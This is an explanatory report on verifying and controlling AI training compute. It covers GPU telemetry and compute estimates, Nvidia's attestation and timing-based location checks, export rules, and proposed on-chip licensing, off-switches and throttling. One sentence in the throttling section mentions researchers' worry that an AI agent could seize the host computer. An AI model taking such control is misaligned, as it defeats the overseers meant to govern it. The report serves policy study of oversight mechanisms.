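Running the first three tasks continuously for ten minutes raised power use, took up memory and slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100. Few operators would give that up on a GPU in normal use. The test seems better suited to checking that a chip stays idle, for instance under an agreement to stop using it.

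Monfared and colleagues don't rely on Nvidia's counters, but they wrote the overseer's tasks in CUDA with Nvidia's libraries. To use the tasks on AMD or Google chips, someone would have to rewrite them and measure normal response times again. The operator would also have to let the tasks run.

### Estimating the compute a run used

An overseer who knows that a job was training can estimate its total compute from four numbers:

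C = N × P × u × t

N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed, u is the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved, and t is the time in seconds. Job records from a scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers, usually supply N and t. The chip's specification gives P, and telemetry helps estimate u.

Take an invented run on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100's rated peak is about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a common 16-bit format for training. If the chips average 40% of that, the total is

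10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations

The example is just above a threshold in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

Because C is proportional to u, a percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the total. If the true figure is 40% and the overseer uses 35%, both u and C are 12.5% too low. Independent errors in the four numbers combine as

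(ΔC/C)² ≈ (ΔN/N)² + (ΔP/P)² + (Δu/u)² + (Δt/t)²

With errors of 1% in the number of chips, 2% in the time and 12.5% in utilisation, the total is off by about 12.7%, almost all of it because of utilisation.

| Utilisation figure | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.90 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% (true value) | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 46% | 1.18 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 98% | 2.51 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

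An overseer who used the wrong counter might get the 98% in the last row. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel was running. One small kernel that runs constantly would give 100%, even if most of the chip were idle.

DCGM's tensor activity is a much better guide, though it can also overstate the work done. In Nvidia's example, an A100 delivers about 253 trillion operations a second while DCGM shows 93% tensor activity. The A100's rated peak is 312 trillion, so 93% activity would suggest 290 trillion, about 15% too high. The chip was probably running below its top clock speed. An overseer could correct for this using the clock readings. A 15% overestimate would turn a true figure of 40% into the 46% in the table.

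An H100's peak throughput is also twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so an overseer who assumes the wrong number format could make an estimate that is off by a factor of two.

An overseer with no utilisation data can still estimate an upper limit on a training run's compute by assuming that every chip ran at its peak. At peak, about 3,900 H100s would perform 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 30 days. A smaller H100 cluster couldn't reach that total in the same time without using 8-bit arithmetic.

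*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, also describes estimates based on the model's parameters. For a standard transformer, the usual formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens, which counts two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A hardware estimate far above this figure could point to undeclared training, but it could also come from failed runs or from recomputing activations to save memory. The lab supplies the parameter and token counts, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of the lab's records.

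### Who sees the data

A lab that runs its own cluster can read everything in the table of interfaces, but one that rents may have to change some settings first. In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, Kambli explains how customers of Crusoe, a neocloud, can get access to the detailed counters.

Cloud operators can see a lot without logging in to a customer's machine. Google's *GCE GPU monitoring guide* describes telemetry that Google collects from its infrastructure. Operators who also run the scheduler know who submitted a job, which servers it used and when it stopped. Nvidia now owns the developer of Slurm, a widely used scheduler. With job records and tensor activity, an operator could make the whole compute estimate without seeing the lab's code.

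Chipmakers don't automatically receive telemetry from the chips they have sold. Nvidia gets it from customers who enrol in Fleet Intelligence. The data listed in its *Data Collection Rationale* include GPU serial numbers, IP addresses, energy use, tensor activity and NVLink traffic, which would let Nvidia estimate how much compute a large training run on an enrolled cluster used. Google makes TPUs and usually also operates the cloud they run in.

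Regulators have the least direct access. The European Commission (2025) accepts compute estimates based on either hardware use or the model's architecture, but the provider makes the estimate and keeps the records. A regulator would need a legal power or an agreement to get the readings behind the estimate.

### Convenience, dependence and ambiguity

Chipmaker-defined counters are convenient because they are already on every chip, cost almost nothing to read and mean roughly the same thing across a product line. This is why Rahman and Tajdari could use one set of readings on nine GPU models. Installing separate sensors in every data centre would cost an auditor far more.

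The same auditor depends on the chipmaker to keep each counter, document it and make it accurate. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator can't forge the readings. They say that preventing forgery would require a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission and protection for the monitoring software. Outsiders can't add a tamper-resistant way to read the counters on Nvidia's GPUs, even with portable software, because only Nvidia can sign the firmware.

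Labs have commercial reasons to keep even this telemetry private. Chip counts and utilisation reveal how much a lab spends and how efficiently it trains, and a run's dates could hint at a product launch. Very detailed measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting only averages over long periods or a final compute total, but would then have less evidence to check against the lab's account.

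Some workloads would remain ambiguous even with perfect readings. In reinforcement learning, most of the run may go to generating answers rather than updating the model's weights, so much of it looks like inference. Labs also use finished models to write training data for new ones. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists this among the activities that count towards a model's training compute in the EU. On the chip, writing training data looks the same as answering customers' questions, so an overseer would have to ask the lab where the text went.

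## Who can verify a chip's identity, firmware and location?

Anyone can check the signature on an Nvidia chip's report of its identity and firmware, but the check depends on keys and reference values that only Nvidia controls. Location is easier to verify independently, because an outsider with its own servers can measure how long a chip takes to respond. The US government wants this kind of evidence to catch smuggled AI chips, and Nvidia runs the tool that will probably supply much of it.

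### How a chip proves its identity and firmware

Attestation is harder to fake than telemetry because the chip signs its statement with a key that the operator can't read. That key and the code that protects it are the chip's root of trust, and if either is compromised, nothing the chip signs is reliable.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, checks each supported GPU daily or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia describes the process in these steps:

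1. The agent on the customer's server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using a certificate on the device that leads back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares the measurements with Reference Integrity Manifests, files of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware.
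5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the customer's dashboard and in reports.

A measurement is a hash of the firmware, m = H(firmware), and changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. In a typical scheme, the verifier also sends a random number, n, and the chip returns m with a signature, s, that covers both m and n. The verifier then makes three checks:

- The chip's certificate leads back to Nvidia's root key, so the chip is genuine.
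- The signature s is valid for m and n, so nobody altered the answer or reused an old one.
- m matches the value in Nvidia's manifest, so the firmware is a version that Nvidia released.

A GPU gives the same result whether it is idle or training a frontier model, so a pass doesn't show what the chip is working on. A GPU whose official firmware has an undiscovered flaw also passes. The signature protects only the measurements, not the utilisation figures and IP addresses that the agent collects.

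Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but its attestation does not work on Hopper, the oldest generation, which includes the H100 and H200. An H100 can sign evidence about itself in confidential computing mode, the feature that Gu and colleagues studied, so the limitation is probably in the service, not the chip. An operator can enrol its H100s, but until Nvidia extends attestation to them, Fleet Intelligence has no signed proof that they are the chips the operator claims.

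### What is open, and what only Nvidia controls

The agent's source code is public, so a customer can see what the agent sends before installing it. An auditor could build a version that sends the same evidence somewhere else, but the parts that make the evidence trustworthy are much harder to replace.

| Part of the system | Who controls it now | Could someone else take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the server | Nvidia publishes it; the operator installs it | Yes |
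| Keys and certificates in the chip | Nvidia | No, for chips that already exist |
| Reference values | Nvidia | Others can copy them, but can't confirm that the firmware behind them is honest |
| Comparing evidence with reference values | Nvidia, through NRAS | Yes, with Nvidia's certificates and manifests |
| Servers that time the chip's replies | Whoever runs the location system | Yes |
| List of where each chip should be | Nvidia, its distributors and their customers each hold part of it | Yes, if a regulator requires them to share it |

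A third party can verify a chip without sending anything to NRAS. Nvidia publishes a local verifier, which checks the signature and compares the measurements on the user's computer. The auditor still needs Nvidia's root certificate and manifests, and the software normally checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked the chip's certificate. An auditor at a site with no internet connection could bring saved copies of these files, although they would go out of date.

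So an auditor can do without Nvidia's service but still has to trust Nvidia. If the company issued a manifest for firmware with a hidden function, the local verifier would accept that firmware, just as NRAS would. Comparing firmware measurements across a thousand chips would expose a chip with unusual firmware, but it wouldn't show whether the firmware on the rest does only what Nvidia says it does. To check that, someone would have to read the source code, compile it and get the same hash, but Nvidia keeps the code closed. An open root of trust shared by several chipmakers would let outsiders inspect more of what these checks depend on.

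### What AMD, Google and Amazon offer

AMD's attestation is best established on its server CPUs. In SEV-SNP mode, the processor signs a report about a customer's virtual machine, and anyone can check the signature with certificates that AMD publishes, without sending AMD the report. AMD also advertises firmware-integrity checks for its recent Instinct GPUs. An auditor would need evidence from the GPU itself, because a valid CPU report doesn't establish which accelerator is in the same server or what firmware it runs.

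Google puts its own security chips, called Titan, in its servers to check firmware at start-up. Since late 2025, it has also used attestation for Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs. A user's device checks a signed statement about the server before sending private data. This helps protect the user from an intruder or a rogue employee. It protects less well against Google as a company, which designs the chip, controls the keys and runs the building.

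Amazon's Nitro system signs statements about the software in a customer's virtual machine. For a customer who rents Trainium, these statements mainly cover the computer that hosts the accelerator.

Google and Amazon have less need to locate their chips remotely, because they keep most of them in data centres they run. AMD, like Nvidia, sells its GPUs to other companies and can lose track of them.

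### How timing can locate a chip

GPS is poorly suited to finding AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that an operator could fake them. The main alternative is to time a message. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

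d = 200 × (t − p) / 2

where d is in kilometres, t is the time in milliseconds until the answer arrives, and p is the time the chip spends preparing it. If the signal spends 1 millisecond travelling, the chip is within 100 km.

An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes timing as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Without the signature, an operator could put a cheap computer next to the landmark and have it answer for a GPU in another country.

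Timing is most useful for ruling places out. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Singapore and the signal spends 5 milliseconds travelling, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. That rules out mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km away, but the chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

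The estimate is less precise when cables don't run in a straight line, and they rarely do. If a cable takes 150 km to reach a chip 100 km away, the timing shows only that the chip is within 150 km. An uncertainty of half a millisecond in p adds another 50 km, and producing a signature can take longer than the signal's trip. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the chip and the landmark agree on a secret key beforehand, then timing a much quicker calculation. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. One millisecond would then put the chip within 150 km instead of 100.

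In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a detailed assessment of these methods. CSET estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back. That accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres. Singapore and Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centres, are less than 20 miles apart.

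CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges location methods by their accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether an outsider can verify the result. It prefers timing-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. It expects timing to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location, and that timing can't show who is using the chip.

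CSET and IAPS describe the cost differently. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's preferred system includes physical inspections, which may explain much of the difference.

Some methods don't need landmarks. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes machines that regularly check whether their original neighbours are still there. A smuggler could avoid raising an alarm only by moving the whole group. This check reveals less about the customer than a location would.

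### How an optional product became a requirement

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". Customers would use it to find overheating or underused GPUs and to group their machines by location. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that it could also deter smuggling, but only where operators chose to use it. Reuters reported that the software would estimate location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can.

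In the same announcement, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware or kill switches. China's internet regulator had raised this suspicion that summer, as Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and to cloud customers. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

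The US government then tightened its own rules. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, released a rule on remote access. Earlier controls mostly covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't import them could often rent them in a third country. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to close this gap.

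The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this second requirement, but the exporter must report the transaction.

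Attestation and timing help little with the remote-access part of the rule. A chip could be genuine, run official firmware and sit where its licence allows while it trains a model for a company in Beijing. To find this out, a regulator needs customer contracts, ownership records and evidence of how much computing each customer used. The cloud operator holds most of these.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is probably a small share of the millions it has sold. Voltgrid News found that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. Without a list of models, nobody outside Nvidia can tell how many of the enrolled GPUs will be Hopper chips, which the service can't attest.

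*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that records from Fleet Intelligence feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It cites a Bloomberg report that describes the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American seller of Nvidia GPUs with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the new US rules were time-consuming for customers who had already passed background checks, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for GPUs. His answer suggests that companies might adopt the tool to get approval even if Nvidia doesn't compel them to use it.

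### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, and requiring that credible evidence of diversion or tampering be reported to the government.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Commerce would also have a year to require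 companies to report any chip whose mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that the chip hasn't been diverted.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An operator who knew the date could move chips back into place before the inspectors arrived. She also points out that requirements for more advanced mechanisms might not apply until about four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to study the mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Commerce could also decide not to require them.

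In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

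The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Nvidia's staff could believe that Nvidia can time a reply from a GPU, while the association doubts that every chipmaker can run a reliable system in every country. But by December Nvidia was requiring some customers to use a verification tool, which made the broad claim that verification is infeasible hard to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a narrower objection, that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers that companies install in complicated and often opaque ways. Occasional timing checks are less demanding than real-time tracking, but they don't show who controls the server.

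In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that he had signalled his support for the first time.

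By the next day, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills, and publication of the text was expected within days. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than checking a company's records, while location tracking needs evidence from the chip or an inspector. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law, but the final wording could still change what chipmakers have to do.

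Scott gave his approval shortly before the committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company it is investigating over possible diversion. Huang conceded that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's department would write the rules under the Chip Security Act.

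### When the seller supplies the evidence

In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fleet Intelligence would provide some of that oversight, but it is run by Nvidia, whose sales the committee is investigating.

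There is a good case for starting with Nvidia's tool. It already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, whereas the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose any requirement. The tool is free, installs as ordinary software, and works with chips already in data centres. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that location checks can build on attestation features that advanced chips already have, and says developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s. A government that insisted on new hardware would have to wait for the next generation of chips, and would still know nothing about those it had already allowed companies to export.

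Nvidia would also have to take part in almost any alternative, since nobody else can issue certificates for its chips. Some supporters of the Act, such as the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, consider it an advantage that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. The group also says that on-site audits could cover data centres with no internet connection. A cloud company might reasonably prefer to send its telemetry to a supplier rather than to a foreign government.

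The arrangement's weakness is that Nvidia has mixed incentives. It risks penalties and the loss of political support if restricted chips reach China, and both risks are large after November's events, but it also earns money from the customers it would have to report. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Even if he is right, much depends on what a seller believes about its customers, and a seller has some reason not to investigate them too closely.

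Nvidia is unlikely to fake a passing result, because that would be a serious fraud that a single employee could expose. There is more room for bias in its everyday decisions about which customers must enrol, how long a GPU can be out of contact before anyone asks why, and when a suspicious pattern is worth reporting to BIS. Publishing the agent's source code doesn't reveal any of these decisions.

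Chips that don't report are the hardest to verify, because a smuggler has no reason to run the agent. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and diverts 200 of them to China. The remaining 9,800 report every day and pass every check, so a regulator who sees only the results finds nothing wrong. A regulator who also knows that the company bought 10,000 can ask about the other 200, which might be broken, in storage or gone. The check therefore needs an independent list of which chips each customer received and where they should be. IAPS recommends pairing timing with a central chip registry. Rehman notes that the House committee's bill would let Commerce keep such records but wouldn't require it to.

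With that list, a regulator could also test Nvidia's evidence without relying on its software. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at the neocloud and ask to see 100 GPUs, chosen at random from the serial numbers of all 10,000. Each choice has a 2% chance of being one of the missing GPUs, so the probability that at least one is missing from the sample is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The inspectors would have an 87% chance of finding a problem after checking 1% of the chips. If they checked only GPUs that appear in Fleet Intelligence, they would have no chance of finding one, because the missing GPUs never enrolled.

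CSET proposes dividing the work so that no company reports on itself alone. Companies would try different methods at first, and BIS would then mandate those that work best. One body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark and reporting servers. Nvidia would still supply the certificates and reference values. The third party could itself measure how long a chip took to reply and would know when it stopped replying, so Nvidia couldn't dismiss a missing reply without the third party knowing.

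## Who could throttle, license or stop training on a chip?

The lab that runs a training job and the cloud operator that hosts it can both stop the job today, whatever chips it uses. It is much harder to make the chip itself slow down or stop when it lacks permission to run. On chips already sold, only the company that signs the firmware can add such a control. Governments cannot do either directly and have to act through one of these companies.

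### Who can stop a run today

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Cancel the job, or add code that pauses it when the model fails a test | The lab can remove the code |
| Cloud operator | Suspend the account, cut the network or the power | Has no hold over a lab that owns its data centre |
| Chipmaker | Sign firmware that restricts what the chip does | The owner has to install it |
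| Government | Order any of the three to act, or block future chip sales | Needs legal authority over the company |

The lab has the most precise control over a training run. It can pause at a checkpoint, change the training data and resume, while an operator who cuts the power destroys any work the lab hasn't saved. Neither needs a separate tool for each make of chip, so software lock-in has little effect on who can stop a run in a data centre whose owner cooperates.

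Lock-in matters more when the owner doesn't cooperate, or when smugglers have moved the chips somewhere regulators can't go. An overseer then needs a control that works inside the chip, and has to find out who can install one.

### Why the maker controls chips already sold

A recent Nvidia GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also has rollback protection, a counter that only increases and blocks firmware with a lower version number. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that Nvidia's documentation lists both features for the H100. They are meant to stop attackers, but they also restrict regulators. An H100 wouldn't start a government's licensing firmware, however well written, unless Nvidia signed it.

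Nvidia also keeps the chip's design secret, so a government would struggle to write the program. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that firmware controls would probably need substantial help from chip designers. They add that other companies make some of the programmable parts around an accelerator. For example, the maker of a network card could write firmware that blocks traffic between machines, which would stop a large training run but not a job on a single server.

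Nvidia can't force anyone to install an update, however. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to do so, or make it a condition of favourable treatment when owners next apply to buy chips. Nvidia could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on an established cloud company, but someone with smuggled H100s has no warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware.

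### Licences that run out

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using firmware updates to make chips lock themselves when they detect tampering or move to an unauthorised area, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) itself, which presents this as a supplement to export controls and not as perfect security. Petrie works out a simpler scheme, offline licensing, in much more detail. A licence is a small signed file that lets one particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles:

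1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence it hasn't used.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It records the licence number in permanent memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

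Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds

or roughly a week. The operator can bring in licences by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version in which the chip drops to a reduced capacity when its licence expires.

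The scheme needs no new silicon if the chip already has signed firmware, rollback protection and permanent memory that attackers can't easily rewrite. That memory could run out, since Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover less than two years of weekly licences. Restarting the chip also erases what remains of the current licence.

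Petrie would give the licensing keys to regulators rather than chipmakers, because chipmakers might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. Perhaps two-thirds of the regulators would have to sign. But the regulators' public key is stored in firmware that Nvidia signs, so Nvidia could end their control over licensing by releasing a version with a different key or no licence check.

Offline licensing in firmware has been designed, but no prototype has been published. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and deployment about a year. Someone with expensive equipment could probably defeat the licensing on individual chips, but doing so reliably on thousands would be much harder.

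### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted one kind of workload before. In February 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards that couldn't display graphics.

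Owners can replace a driver, so Nvidia didn't rely on it alone to limit mining on the GeForce RTX 3060. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes a company spokesman who said that the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another through a "secure handshake". Nvidia didn't limit older cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* calls this fair to people who had bought their cards to mine with, and suggests that limiting those cards might have had legal repercussions.

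The limiter failed within weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that in March the company released a developer driver that included internal code and removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew that driver, and Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* describes a later one that restored the limit. In 2022, the driver update that added support for the RTX 4090 appeared to remove the limit from the older cards altogether, according to Digital Trends. Ethereum had stopped using mining that September, so the limit had little purpose left.

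A maker can therefore single out one workload on a mass-market chip, but a faulty release can undo the restriction, and the maker can lift it whenever it wants. Training would be harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which repeated one fixed algorithm, because a lab can change its model design, number format and batch size. Offline licensing avoids this difficulty by stopping all work on an unlicensed chip, which is why Petrie expects it to be simpler to build than the mining limiter was.

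Nvidia would also have less incentive to limit training than it had to limit mining. The mining limit let it sell separate products to two groups of customers, whereas a limit on training would make its most profitable chips less useful. Petrie answers that governments could let chipmakers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

### Off-switches throughout the silicon

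Firmware licensing has a few critical checks that an attacker can concentrate on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

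Each block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance. Petrie chose to keep the chip off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place.

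Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Even an addition this small could complicate the chip's layout. The maker would have to include the blocks during design, because an update could not add them to existing chips.

The factory would build the authorisers' public keys into the circuit, so neither the chip's owner nor its maker could change them later. This would fix the weakness in the firmware scheme, because Nvidia couldn't remove the licence requirement with a new release. But nobody could replace a stolen key either, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. The private keys would stay with the authorisers, who might be national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. Petrie has published only a design, with no test chip.

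### Slowing a chip down

Licensing usually leaves a chip either on or off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that slow AI work by varying amounts, with little effect on other work. The controls restrict how the chip moves data, because AI kernels depend heavily on its fast on-chip memory. This memory includes the L2 cache, which all of a GPU's cores share, and a smaller "shared memory" in each core.

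Ma and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models. The table shows how much speed the main matrix multiplications lost when the researchers cut each resource to an eighth or made the L2 cache delay eight times as long.

| Restriction | Speed lost while reading a prompt | Speed lost while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
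| Less L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |

A model processes a prompt many tokens at a time, so it reuses cached data and needs a large cache. It generates an answer one token at a time, so it spends more of its time waiting for data. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics ones, generally slowed down far less than the language models, although one scientific program also slowed down when shared memory was scarce. Switching off whole cores slowed almost everything.

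Ma and colleagues simulated running finished models, but not training them. Training also processes many tokens at once, so a smaller cache or less bandwidth would probably slow it as well. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, so the L2 delay is relevant there too. But these simulations aren't enough to infer how much a complete training step would slow down, because it also includes a backward pass and an exchange of gradients between chips. If a 30-day training run did lose 80% of its speed, it would take 150 days. That would give an overseer time to investigate, but the lab could still finish the run.

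The controls need small new circuits, with roughly 10,000 or fewer extra one-bit storage elements for each restriction. In the simulations of prompt reading, the chip settled at its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds on an A100. Ma and colleagues worry that an AI agent could gain control of the host computer, so they keep the controls out of reach of all software. They don't specify who or what would trigger the controls, which could be a detector on the chip or an outside authority that sends a signed command. They haven't built the controls in silicon.

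### A second processor to enforce the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce rules more specific than "on" or "off". *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that puts each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, open-source secure processor. Data and instructions pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block them. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system permanently disables the accelerator, for instance by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

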